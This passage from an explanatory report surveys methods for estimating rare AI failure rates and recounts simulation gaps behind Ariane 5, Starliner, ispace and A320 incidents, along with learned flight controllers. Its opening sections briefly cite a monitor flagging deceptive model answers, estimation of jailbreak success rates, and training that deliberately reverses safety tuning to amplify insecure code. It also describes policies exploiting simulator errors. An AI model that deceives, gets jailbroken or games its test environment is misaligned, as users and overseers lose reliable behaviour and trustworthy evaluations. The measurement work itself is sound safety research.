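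Developers mostly measure such behaviour by counting how often it occurs. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz give the example of OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model, in which a monitor flagged 0.17 per cent of the answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts as deceptive. They add that a count of zero can't show whether safety training has made a rare failure rarer.

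Language models have one advantage over aircraft simulators here. Nobody knows the exact probability that a pilot will hesitate for eight seconds, but anyone with full access to a model can calculate the probability of any output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Importance weights are then exact for a given prompt. The overall failure rate still depends on which prompts people send:

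failure rate = Σ (probability of the prompt) × (probability of failure given the prompt)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) addresses the variation between prompts. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the method estimates the probability of a behaviour separately for many prompts, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to the more extreme prompts that a larger number of users would send. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-100,000 chance. If the trend continued, one prompt in 100,000 would have more than a one-in-1,000 chance. The method relies on the trend continuing beyond the sampled prompts, and on those prompts resembling the ones people will send. Developers can take prompts from recorded conversations, but the number of recordings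 limits the smallest rate they can detect directly.

Four methods from 2026 instead adapt importance sampling and splitting to language models.

In Iterative Unalignment, researchers train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, sample from the copy and weight the results. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also penalised the copy at every token for departing from the original. Without this penalty, the copy might learn only one way of producing the event and make the others even harder to find. Their main test event was a chosen token appearing in an output of up to 50 tokens. This failure is artificial, but it allowed them to check their estimates. At each position in an ordinary output, the model's distribution gives the probability that the chosen token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears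 gives a precise estimate of the rate, even if the token never appears.

Training the copy took 38,400 samples per event. For the rare events in the table below, the method still needed about 950 times less computing than direct sampling. The saving was smaller for more complicated events. When an output had to include three particular words in any order, which happened 3.7 times in a million, 4,096 samples were as effective as about 805,000 direct samples, but the method needed only 11 times less computing. For the most common events of this kind, direct sampling needed less computing.

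Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) measures failures that developers have already tried to train away. Reichherzer and colleagues studied versions of one model from before and after training to write secure code. Reversing the change in token probabilities makes insecure code more common:

log p(α) = log p(before) + α [log p(before) − log p(after)] − log Z

Here Z makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, setting it to 0 gives the earlier one, and higher values amplify the behaviour that training suppressed. In one test, the model had to compare two secret codes without letting the time taken reveal anything about them. At α = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 outputs. The researchers calculated how quickly the probability of each failing output changed with α. The average of these rates is the slope of the logarithm of the failure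 rate, so they could extend a straight line down to α = −1.

Weighted Ensemble is a form of splitting. Liu and colleagues generate many outputs in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by the model's internal activity or by a score for harmful content. They copy outputs in sparse groups and discard some in crowded ones, adjusting the outputs' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. In their main test, a small model wrote children's stories, and the failure was a toxic story.

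*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also divides the route to failure into stages, defined by how close an output is to known failures, as measured in another model's internal representation. It estimates the probability of a successful jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its safety rules, in a population of mostly harmless users.

| Method | Event and model | Reference rate | Samples needed | Error |
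| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative Unalignment | A chosen token within 50 tokens; GPT-2 Small | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million | About 1,100 after training, instead of 92 million | Within a factor of ten in 95 per cent of estimates |
| ALE | Insecure code; Qwen3-8B | Down to a few in 100,000 | About 1,000 checked outputs plus an unchecked scan, instead of up to hundreds of thousands | Within a factor of three for 37 of 41 rates |
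| Weighted Ensemble | A toxic story; TinyStories-33M | 1.24 in 100,000 | About half as many as direct sampling, at best | 4 per cent for the average of 40 runs, but far more for a single run |
| SCARCE | A jailbreak among mostly harmless users; Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 10,000 at the lowest | 100,000 instead of 10 million for a rate of 1 in 100,000, as an illustration | 2.6 per cent, against a reference uncertain by 28 per cent |

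The evidence is strongest for Iterative Unalignment because its true rates were known precisely, but most of its events were unrelated to harm. ALE's failures are real security flaws, and its rates are about a thousand times higher.

The Weighted Ensemble results are less impressive. The reference rate comes from about a million direct samples, which contained about 13 toxic stories. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000, which is larger than the reference rate. Sorting by the toxicity score alone was worse than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues also estimated jailbreak rates for Llama-3.1-8B on three types of harmful request, with five runs of 1,024 samples for each type. At rates of 2.6 and 3.8 per cent, the estimates varied at least as much as those from direct sampling would. At 0.25 per cent, they varied less than half as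 much, which suggests the method may help more with rarer events.

To test SCARCE, Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, which was 5 to 25 per cent of the time, and multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers, such as one user in 1,000. The failures were rare only because of this multiplication, so SCARCE's small error doesn't show that it can find failures that seldom happen under attack. Its correction factor also depended on the kind of attack. When they applied it to a different attack method, the error was about 42 per cent, and it fell to 2.9 per cent only after they recalculated the factor with new data.

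### When an estimate misses a kind of failure

All these methods can produce the mistake in the sensor example, where the engineers amplified one kind of failure and missed a more common one. Reichherzer and colleagues observed this in one coding task. They counted 21 failures in ordinary outputs, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000, but none of these failing programs appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling on the amplified outputs gave an estimate that was only 1.3 per cent of the counted rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.8 to 2 per cent. The interval was narrow because it reflected only the variation among the failures in the sample.

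ALE's straight-line estimate was much better in that case, at 1.3 times the counted rate. It doesn't depend on seeing every kind of failure, but the line must stay straight. For another rare failure it gave 12 per cent of the counted rate, and for a more common one, five times the counted rate. Reichherzer and colleagues report both estimates so that a large disagreement can serve as a warning.

Better diagnostics from the same sample don't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues adjust their training by checking how evenly the weights are spread, but acknowledge that the observed weights can't show whether the copy has missed other ways of producing the event. SCARCE's mathematical guarantee limits only overestimates. Under its assumptions, the estimate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than 20 times the true rate. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs a limit on how far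 the estimate could fall below the true rate.

Changing what counts as a failure can cause the same error. Liu and colleagues tuned two existing importance-sampling methods to find very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold without taking new samples. At the lowest threshold, both methods' estimates were off by about 60 per cent, because their samples were concentrated on the most toxic outputs. Weighted Ensemble always samples from the original model, and the estimates from its better versions were off by 1 to 2 per cent.

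Ordinary runs can help reveal when an importance-sampling estimate is too low. In the coding task above, 100,000 unaltered outputs would have contained about 12 failures, while the estimate implied that there would probably be none. If the ordinary runs contain no failures, their 3/n upper limit remains valid even if the amplified sample missed some failures, and engineers can report it beside the lower estimate.

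### From single responses to long-running agents

These language-model results concern single responses, most of them short. An agent may work for hours, write hundreds of thousands of tokens and receive thousands of replies from its environment.

In principle, importance sampling still applies. The probability of a whole run is the product of the agent's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each reply. If engineers alter only the agent, the environment's terms are the same in p and q and cancel out:

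w = Π p(action | history) / q(action | history)

Engineers therefore don't need to know how likely each tool reply was. But the estimate applies only to that simulated environment, and altering the agent doesn't make rare replies more common. If an agent deletes the wrong files only when a backup service fails halfway through a task, engineers have to make that fault more common as well. To correct the estimate for this change, they need to know how often the fault happens in real use.

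Long runs also make the weights unstable. Suppose that tokens are independent and that altering the agent raises the average square of each token's weight from 1 to 1.01. The average square of the whole run's weight is then 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6, after 50 tokens, but about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens, at which point a few runs would dominate the estimate. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the saving in computing fell only modestly, from about 1,750-fold at 10 tokens to 950-fold at 50. Engineers could keep the weights stable in longer runs by altering only a few decisions, such as whether to issue a delete command, if they know which decisions matter.

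Splitting avoids this growth in the weights, but it requires copying the full state of a run partway through. Engineers can copy a sandboxed computer and its files, but not a live account or another company's service. Splitting also requires stages that lead towards the failure, such as finding a password, gaining access and issuing a command. An agent that misreads one instruction may go straight from normal work to deleting the wrong folder, without passing through any such stages.

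The hardest part of estimating a rare failure rate is checking the estimate. If each run lasts an hour, the 100 million runs needed to measure a one-in-a-million rate directly would take about 11,400 years of agent time. Researchers could check an estimator on failures that happen once in 1,000 runs, but it may still be wrong about rarer ones. In Reichherzer and colleagues' tests on longer pieces of code, the amplified samples included at least 82 per cent of the known failures in every case where the failure rate was above 3 in 1,000. They included few or none in three cases, all with failure rates of about one in 10,000.

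## Accident investigations that found gaps in simulation

Accident investigators work back from a failure in real use to the tests that missed it, whereas the methods described so far use a simulator to support a claim about real use. Three failures in spaceflight and one on an airliner show different ways in which those tests can be inadequate.

### Ariane 5 and the missing component

Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, at an altitude of 3,700 metres. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss to the inertial reference system. The system had two identical units, one active and one on standby, that measured the rocket's motion and sent the measurements to the main computer, which steered the engines.

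The units ran software from the older Ariane 4, including a routine that aligned them before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for a short time into the flight so the launch team could quickly resume a countdown stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but its engineers kept it. The routine converted a 64-bit number that depended on horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large.

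The specification required a unit to shut down after such an error. Its designers were planning for random hardware failures, which would normally leave the other unit working. But both units ran the same software on much the same measurements. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened.

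Engineers had run many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, in which the main computer's commands changed the rocket's simulated motion and the new motion went back to the computer. These simulations covered degraded trajectories and equipment failures, and used many of the real components. However, engineers replaced the inertial units with software that generated the readings a unit would send, and connected the real units only to check wiring and communication. The replacement software did not include the alignment routine, so the simulations could not reproduce its overflow.

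The engineers did this because the supplier had already qualified the units and the test facility could not generate signals accurate enough for them. Simulating a broken unit also required a model, and the facility updated its simulation every 6 milliseconds while the units worked in steps of 1 millisecond. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the engineers should have given up some accuracy to test the whole system. It also found that the supplier never tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory, because their specification left it out.

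The missing test was feasible. According to Lions, the closed-loop simulations could have included almost the entire inertial system. The supplier could also have fed a unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable rotated it. After the accident, engineers ran the units' software on the trajectory recorded in flight and reproduced the failure. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as is technically feasible. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the board's measures could cost up to $320 million.

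In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) disagreed with the board's emphasis on software errors and argued that the underlying mistakes were in how engineers had captured the requirements of the new rocket and its environment, and in how they had designed and sized its computing system. The conversion had been adequate for Ariane 4, but the number's range had changed for Ariane 5. On this view, a better test would have caught the mistake, but only late, and someone should have noticed the change in range much earlier.

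### Starliner and the missing sequence

Boeing's Starliner capsule launched without a crew on 20 December 2019 for its first orbital flight, which was supposed to include docking with the International Space Station. Its Atlas V rocket sets the correct mission time during the final countdown, but a coding error made Starliner copy the time from the rocket before then, according to NASA's account of the independent review. Starliner's clock was therefore about 11 hours wrong. After separating from the rocket, the capsule followed the timetable for a different part of the mission and missed the engine burn that should have put it into orbit. An intermittent radio link then hampered the controllers' attempts to take over. They got the capsule into orbit, but it had used too much propellant to reach the station and landed two days after launch.

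Boeing had simulated the launch and the later phases separately. The launch test ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the capsule's wrong clock setting had any effect. A test of the next phase has to start with a clock setting, and if engineers supply the correct one, the test will miss the error.

John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, told reporters in February 2020 that a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and that the team had thought it more effective to test the mission in parts. He acknowledged that the launch test would have revealed the problem if it had continued until the missed burn, which was due about half an hour after launch.

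The failure prompted Boeing and NASA to review other parts of the software while Starliner was still in orbit. They found a second error, in the sequence for discarding the service module, which carries the main engines. The error could have made the module's thrusters fire wrongly and push the module back into the crew capsule. Engineers corrected the software before Starliner landed. According to Mulholland, Boeing had tested this sequence with an emulator in place of the real propulsion controller, so this error was more like Ariane's than the first one was.

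A NASA release republished by SpaceRef lists 61 corrective and preventive actions for the two software errors. The completed review made 80 recommendations. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* highlights one of them, an end-to-end test before each flight with as much flight hardware as possible. Starliner reached the station on its second uncrewed flight in May 2022, but on its first crewed flight, in June 2024, several thrusters failed during the approach. An end-to-end software test would reveal that kind of problem only if it included real thrusters under realistic conditions or an accurate model of how they heat up.

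### ispace and the changed environment

The Japanese company ispace tried to land a spacecraft on the Moon in April 2023. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but ispace (2023) later determined from flight data that it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell and crashed.

The lander's software compared the altitude from a laser rangefinder with its own estimate. If the two differed by too much, it treated the rangefinder as faulty and relied on the estimate. On the way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater and the measured altitude suddenly rose by about 3 kilometres. The reading was correct, but the software rejected it and ignored the rangefinder from then on. The rule was a reasonable precaution against a broken sensor, but software with only one sensor and no map of the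 terrain can mistake a cliff for a sensor fault, because both can produce the same sudden jump.

In February 2021, ispace completed its critical design review, the checkpoint at which engineers approve a detailed design. It later moved the landing site to Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles wide. Deccan Herald reports that the team thought the new site would be more interesting. The company had run numerous landing simulations, but it concluded that they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route and that the change of site had affected its plan for verification and validation.

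Of the four missing tests, this was probably the easiest to run. A NASA spacecraft had been mapping the Moon's elevation by laser since 2009, so engineers could have taken the heights along the new route from that map and repeated the existing simulations, feeding the corresponding altitudes to the landing software. They didn't need to imagine an unfamiliar hazard. The company corrected this gap but still had a different one, and its second lander crashed in June 2025 after its laser rangefinder took too long to return valid altitudes.

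### The Airbus A320 and a probable missing fault

The evidence is less complete for JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 that pitched down on 30 October 2025, because investigators have not published a final report. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the American investigators' records. The autopilot stayed on, and 22 of the 124 people aboard had minor injuries.

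The Airbus A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control its pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes JetBlue's report to the American regulator, in which technicians used flight-recorder data to identify the second ELAC as the cause. According to the French investigator BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds, and control was probably switching from one ELAC to the other at the time.

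There is therefore good evidence that the computer malfunctioned, although the official wording remains cautious. The American investigators describe the ELAC's software design as a "possible contributing factor", and their inquiry was still open in August 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued in July, uses the same phrase for an ELAC malfunction and does not mention radiation.

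The radiation explanation comes from Airbus, which publicly blamed "intense solar radiation" (Airbus, 2025). *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), its alert to airlines, describes a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running software version L104. Airbus reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other causes in its simulator.

The space-weather record makes the solar part of the explanation unlikely. *SIDC Space Weather Briefing* (Rodriguez, 2025) lists no flares of the strongest class, X, between 27 October and 2 November, and only one of the next class, M. That flare peaked on 2 November, more than two days after the incident (STCE, 2025). *Viewing archive of Friday, 31 October 2025* (SpaceWeatherLive, 2025) shows that the flow of high-energy protons past Earth had stayed below the alert threshold for the previous 24 hours. A weekly bulletin reproduced by MT Shortwave (2025)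 attributes the minor geomagnetic storming on 30 and 31 October to a fast stream of solar wind. Such a stream disturbs Earth's magnetic field without sending energetic particles down to cruising altitude.

Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey, told Space.com in *Struck by a cosmic ray* that solar radiation that day was far below the level that affects aircraft electronics. Dyer and SIDC both favour a cosmic ray from outside the solar system as the cause. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so low solar radiation is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. A flipped bit can also disappear when the computer overwrites it, so investigators may have no direct evidence. Airbus's finding that L104 is vulnerable to bit flips is therefore better supported than its inference that one caused this incident.

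The recall made sense whichever kind of particle was responsible. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to change the software on about 6,000 aircraft before their next flight, warning that in the worst case an uncommanded movement of the elevators could overload the structure. The fix was to return to the previous version, L103+, although the July directive also permits other unaffected versions. By early December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. FAA (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft of these models might need it, at three hours of work each.

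Suppose ordinary cosmic rays caused one such pitch-down per 10 million flight hours. If each of the 6,000 aircraft flew ten hours a day, the fleet would have one about every 167 days. The solar storm on 11 November briefly raised radiation tenfold. If a storm kept radiation at that level for a whole day, the chance of a pitch-down somewhere in the fleet that day would be about 6 per cent.

It is less clear what Airbus simulated before it released L104, because neither Airbus nor the investigators have published those tests. The update probably introduced this vulnerability, since earlier versions were unaffected according to Airbus's alert, although SIDC writes that the original certification did not fully consider it. The alert lists L104 as part of an upgrade called "Safety Beyond Standard". Daniels suspects that the update added a function that the other computer did not cross-check, and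 that the software did too little to protect critical data, but he calls this a guess. According to a message in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, ELAC manufacturer Thales told Reuters that the function in question depended on software that Thales was not responsible for.

Engineers could have tested for such a fault with a neutron beam. The one that NASA and Honeywell used in 2004 compressed about a million flight hours of neutron strikes into each hour. At the assumed rate of one pitch-down per 10 million flight hours, a similar beam would produce one every ten hours on average, and 30 hours would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Airbus was already studying the natural radiation. Science in School's *What does particle physics have to do with aviation safety?* describes flights that began in November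 2021 to measure neutrons at 12 kilometres for Airbus's avionics division. A beam test could still have missed the flaw if the computers were vulnerable only while switching control and the test never made them switch.

### Four kinds of gap

The table sorts the cases by the main thing missing from the tests.

| Gap | Case | What the tests left out | Why | A test that could have found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
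| Missing component | Ariane 5, 1996 | The real inertial units | Engineers considered them already qualified and hard to supply with accurate signals | Closed-loop simulation with the real units |
| Missing sequence | Starliner, 2019 | The transition from launch to free flight | A full run took more than 25 hours | Continuing the launch test to the first burn |
| Changed environment | ispace, 2023 | The terrain on the way to the new site | The site changed after the design review | Replaying the mapped terrain |
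| Missing fault | A320, 2025 (provisional) | Probably bit flips in the new software | Unknown | Injected bit flips or a neutron beam |

Some accidents fit more than one category. Ariane 5 also involved a changed environment, because its engineers reused an old unit on a faster rocket. The real units would have passed a simulation of Ariane 4's trajectory, so a useful test needed both the real units and Ariane 5's trajectory. Starliner's first error was in a sequence, and its second involved a missing component.

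Repeating the existing simulations would not have helped in any of the three spaceflight cases. In the formula for the limit after n clean runs, the Starliner and ispace gaps belong in u, the share of real conditions missing from the simulator. The Ariane gap belongs mainly in d, the amount by which the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one, because the simulated units kept working on a trajectory that made the real ones shut down.

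Safeguards also contributed to two of the losses. Ariane's inertial units shut down because the software treated an overflow like a hardware failure, and ispace's lander rejected a correct measurement because the software treated it as a sensor fault. Fault-handling coverage counts only real faults, so it can be high even when a safeguard also reacts to healthy equipment. Testers need a separate set of runs in which nothing is broken but conditions are unusual, and should count how often a safeguard intervenes.

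Tests of AI agents can have the same four gaps. A simulated email server may lack the real one's delays and limits. A test may start every task with an empty memory, although a deployed agent carries over notes from earlier tasks. A company may give an agent a much larger set of files than the one it was tested on. Testers may inject error messages but never a wrong tool reply that looks normal.

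### Prevented failures and hindsight

Accident reports cannot show how often simulation catches dangerous errors. If a simulation reveals an error before launch, engineers correct it and there is no accident to investigate. Simulation could have caught ten dangerous errors in these programmes or ten thousand, and the same four accidents could still have happened. Counting the bugs that engineers fixed after simulated runs would not give the number of dangerous errors caught either, because nobody knows how many of those bugs would have caused an accident.

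Errors that a system tolerates in service are just as hard to count. ANSTO, Australia's nuclear research organisation, points out that redundancy, error-correcting codes and careful software design catch most radiation-induced errors in aircraft. The A380 landing-gear software that Daniels worked on recorded each corrupted value it detected, and Daniels writes that it would be interesting to know how many such errors there have been. Such records could help show how often protections succeed, which accident reports don't cover.

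Investigators also know which simplification in the simulator mattered. Before a flight, engineers have a long list of simplifications, most of them harmless. If a simulator has 40 and each takes a month to remove, removing them all would take more than three years, so the engineers have to choose some without knowing which one hides a fatal error. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The Ariane board was unusually fair about this, setting out the engineers' reasons and accepting them as technically valid.

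The evidence that the missing test would have caught the fault is strongest for Ariane, because engineers reproduced the failure on the ground. For Starliner, the evidence is Boeing's admission and a simple argument about the clock. For the A320, outsiders can't yet tell whether Airbus omitted a bit-flip test or ran one that missed the flaw.

To allow for hindsight, investigators can ask whether a general rule, applied without knowledge of the accident, would have required the test. Lions gives such a rule: engineers may replace a component with a simulator, but only after checking that earlier tests fully covered what the simulator leaves out. Engineers could have applied this rule to Ariane without suspecting an overflow, by checking whether the supplier had tested the units on the new trajectory. Similar rules would be to test every transition between mission phases at least once, and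 to repeat the landing simulations whenever the landing site changes. Each rule adds work to every programme, including those that would have been safe without it. To judge whether the work is worthwhile, investigators would also need to find out how often the same gaps were present in successful flights.

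## Learned controllers tested in simulation, then in flight and on roads

Engineers wrote the software in those accidents by hand and used simulators only to test it. A learned controller is trained in a simulator, so an error in the simulator can create a fault as well as hide one.

### How training exploits a simulator's errors

In reinforcement learning, a neural network reads the state of a simulated vehicle and chooses an action. The simulator calculates what happens next, and a program scores the result. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers call the resulting controller a policy.

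The algorithm cannot distinguish a real advantage from a mistake in the simulator. If a simulated tyre grips slightly too well at one steering angle, training will favour policies that use that angle. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the resulting overestimate "simulation optimization bias". Let J(θ) be the true average score of a policy with settings θ, and Ĵ(θ) its estimated score in simulation. Even if the errors in Ĵ average out to zero for every policy,

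E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ)

because choosing the highest estimate tends to select a policy whose error is in its favour. For example, suppose 1,000 policies would all score 100 in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5. The best-looking policy will score about 116 in simulation, on average, and 100 in reality.

The problem can be worse when the simulator is a neural network that learned from recordings. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a published simulator of this kind for a four-legged robot. The public recordings contain 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, with no falls for a network to learn from. Singh trained policies inside many versions of the simulator, then tested them in a separate physics model. Every simulator Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood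 still.

More accurate predictions did not solve this. Singh also made 18 copies of the original developers' simulator and trained them further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced failing policies. The study used no real robot, so it shows a gap between two simulators. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a training simulator by its prediction error alone. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes building the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy whose simulated and real scores differ most.

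### Domain randomisation

A common precaution is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training. Engineers might randomly choose a new mass, friction, motor strength and sensor delay for each attempt. A trick that works at only one friction value then scores poorly on average. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), researchers showed in 2017 that a vision system could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres after training only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions.

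A policy trained without randomisation or noise can do well in simulation and still fail on the real machine. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained one such policy. In a simulation that also had no randomisation or noise, it survived 95 per cent of its runs on one course, compared with 91 and 94 per cent for two policies trained with randomisation. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomisation vibrated strongly and fell at once.

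*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that randomisation helps when the real system lies within or near the range over which engineers varied the simulation. Too wide a range makes the policy overly cautious, because it must also cope with vehicles that don't exist. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) reports that a humanoid robot's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training with a narrow range, 0.20 with a medium one and 0.27 with a wide one. Randomisation also can't replace a reasonable model. Researchers working on a four-legged robot in 2018 had to improve their simulation of its motors first, and then randomise only the uncertainty that remained.

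Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out when the method is mathematically guaranteed to succeed. They define the gap as the difference in real performance between the best possible policy and the one that randomised training produces:

gap = V(best policy, real world) − V(trained policy, real world)

Here V is the total score over a task of H steps. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap grows no faster than about √H, so the average loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. The policy needs memory for this because it must work out from early experience which of the simulated worlds it is in.

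The guarantee has two conditions that matter for safety. One of the randomised simulators must match the real world exactly, and the policy must be able to get from any state to any other within a limited average time. A crash violates the second condition, since a wrecked aircraft cannot return to level flight, and a policy that learns about its surroundings by trial and error may crash while learning. Chen and colleagues prove that without the second condition the gap can grow in proportion to H, which is as bad as possible.

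Engineers cannot rely on a policy to detect when conditions fall outside the range it trained on. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that AI models cannot robustly detect unfamiliar data. It gives the example of a model that has no training data from below-freezing weather and is inaccurate in the cold. Randomising some settings in simulation does not protect a policy against changes in a setting that nobody thought to vary.

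### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, took learned controllers from simulation to a real fighter in its Air Combat Evolution programme. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulated contest between eight teams that began the programme. In the final, in August 2020, an agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot flew using a virtual-reality headset, and the agent won mainly through quick, accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft met. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had perfect information about the fight, which no real sensor provides.

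According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations also initially lacked rules against overloading the airframe, so nothing discouraged an agent from manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft. Engineers added those rules before the first flights.

The flights used the X-62A, an F-16 the Air Force had modified so that experimental software could control it. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights in December 2022, shared between DARPA's programme and one of the laboratory's own. The opponents and weapons were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but mentions "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving details.

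Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes one such difference in *Autonomy for the World*. It says its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day, then ran on real aircraft hardware before they flew. They were expected to win more than 90 per cent of the fights they began with an advantage. In flight, pilots found that the agents closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots suggested limiting closing speed according to the distance to the target, and engineers added this constraint to the training. The company reports immediate improvements in later tests.

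By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The programme manager declined to say who won because the results were classified.

By the official count, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period (Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights). If one unchanged agent had flown all 21 under similar conditions without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure probability would be about 13 per cent per flight. Because the software changed so much, the flights can't support even that claim about the final version. They were more useful for finding errors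 in the simulations, which engineers could then correct.

### Limits on the agent's authority

The programme could fly such unproven software because safety did not depend on it. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits on the aircraft. As the X-62A approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Shield AI lists further rules for ending an engagement, for example if the aircraft drops below 10,000 feet or comes within 1,000 feet of another one.

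This is the kind of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, with a human pilot as an additional layer. This arrangement also let engineers change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours, because the aircraft's safety case did not depend on the agent.

Safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The official accounts don't give the number of automatic safety trips, which would better measure how often the agents approached a dangerous state.

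The guard works because engineers can express its limits in quantities such as altitude, acceleration and distance, and because the aircraft has a safe condition to return to. It doesn't check whether the agent's tactics make sense or whether the agent is chasing the right aircraft.

### Newer flights with real sensors and targets

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, the X-62A did not use real-world sensors in such tests or face uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, however, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept a T-38 jet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* counts 27 intercepts over eight flights. A parallel campaign tested software rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by its operators, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA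 sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

In Sweden, Saab let an agent called Centaur, made by Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter. According to EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025), the agent manoeuvred for long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire. On its third flight, on 3 June 2025, it faced a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distances and speeds and at times cut off the agent's command data, a simple form of fault injection.

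The Air Force tested domain randomisation in a 2025 project called Have Remy, which trained agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations and moved the best to more detailed ones. At least five agents then flew on the X-62A, in about six flights against simulated missiles. Most of their manoeuvres were as expected, but one agent banked right and pushed the nose down in order to go left, lifting the crew out of their seats. The participants judged that the agents had transferred successfully to flight, but they have not published a numerical comparison of simulated and real behaviour.

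In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot on board who could switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test groups of agents in combat beyond visual range. Because pilots could check the agents in the air, none of these programmes has needed to rely on its simulator for an official verdict, as the F-35 programme did with the Joint Simulation Environment.

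### Checking a Mars rover's route

Engineers on Earth can't take over if a rover's drive on Mars goes wrong, because radio signals take minutes to arrive. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore checks each drive in simulation before sending the commands. In December 2025, JPL checked routes this way that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had planned for the Perseverance rover.

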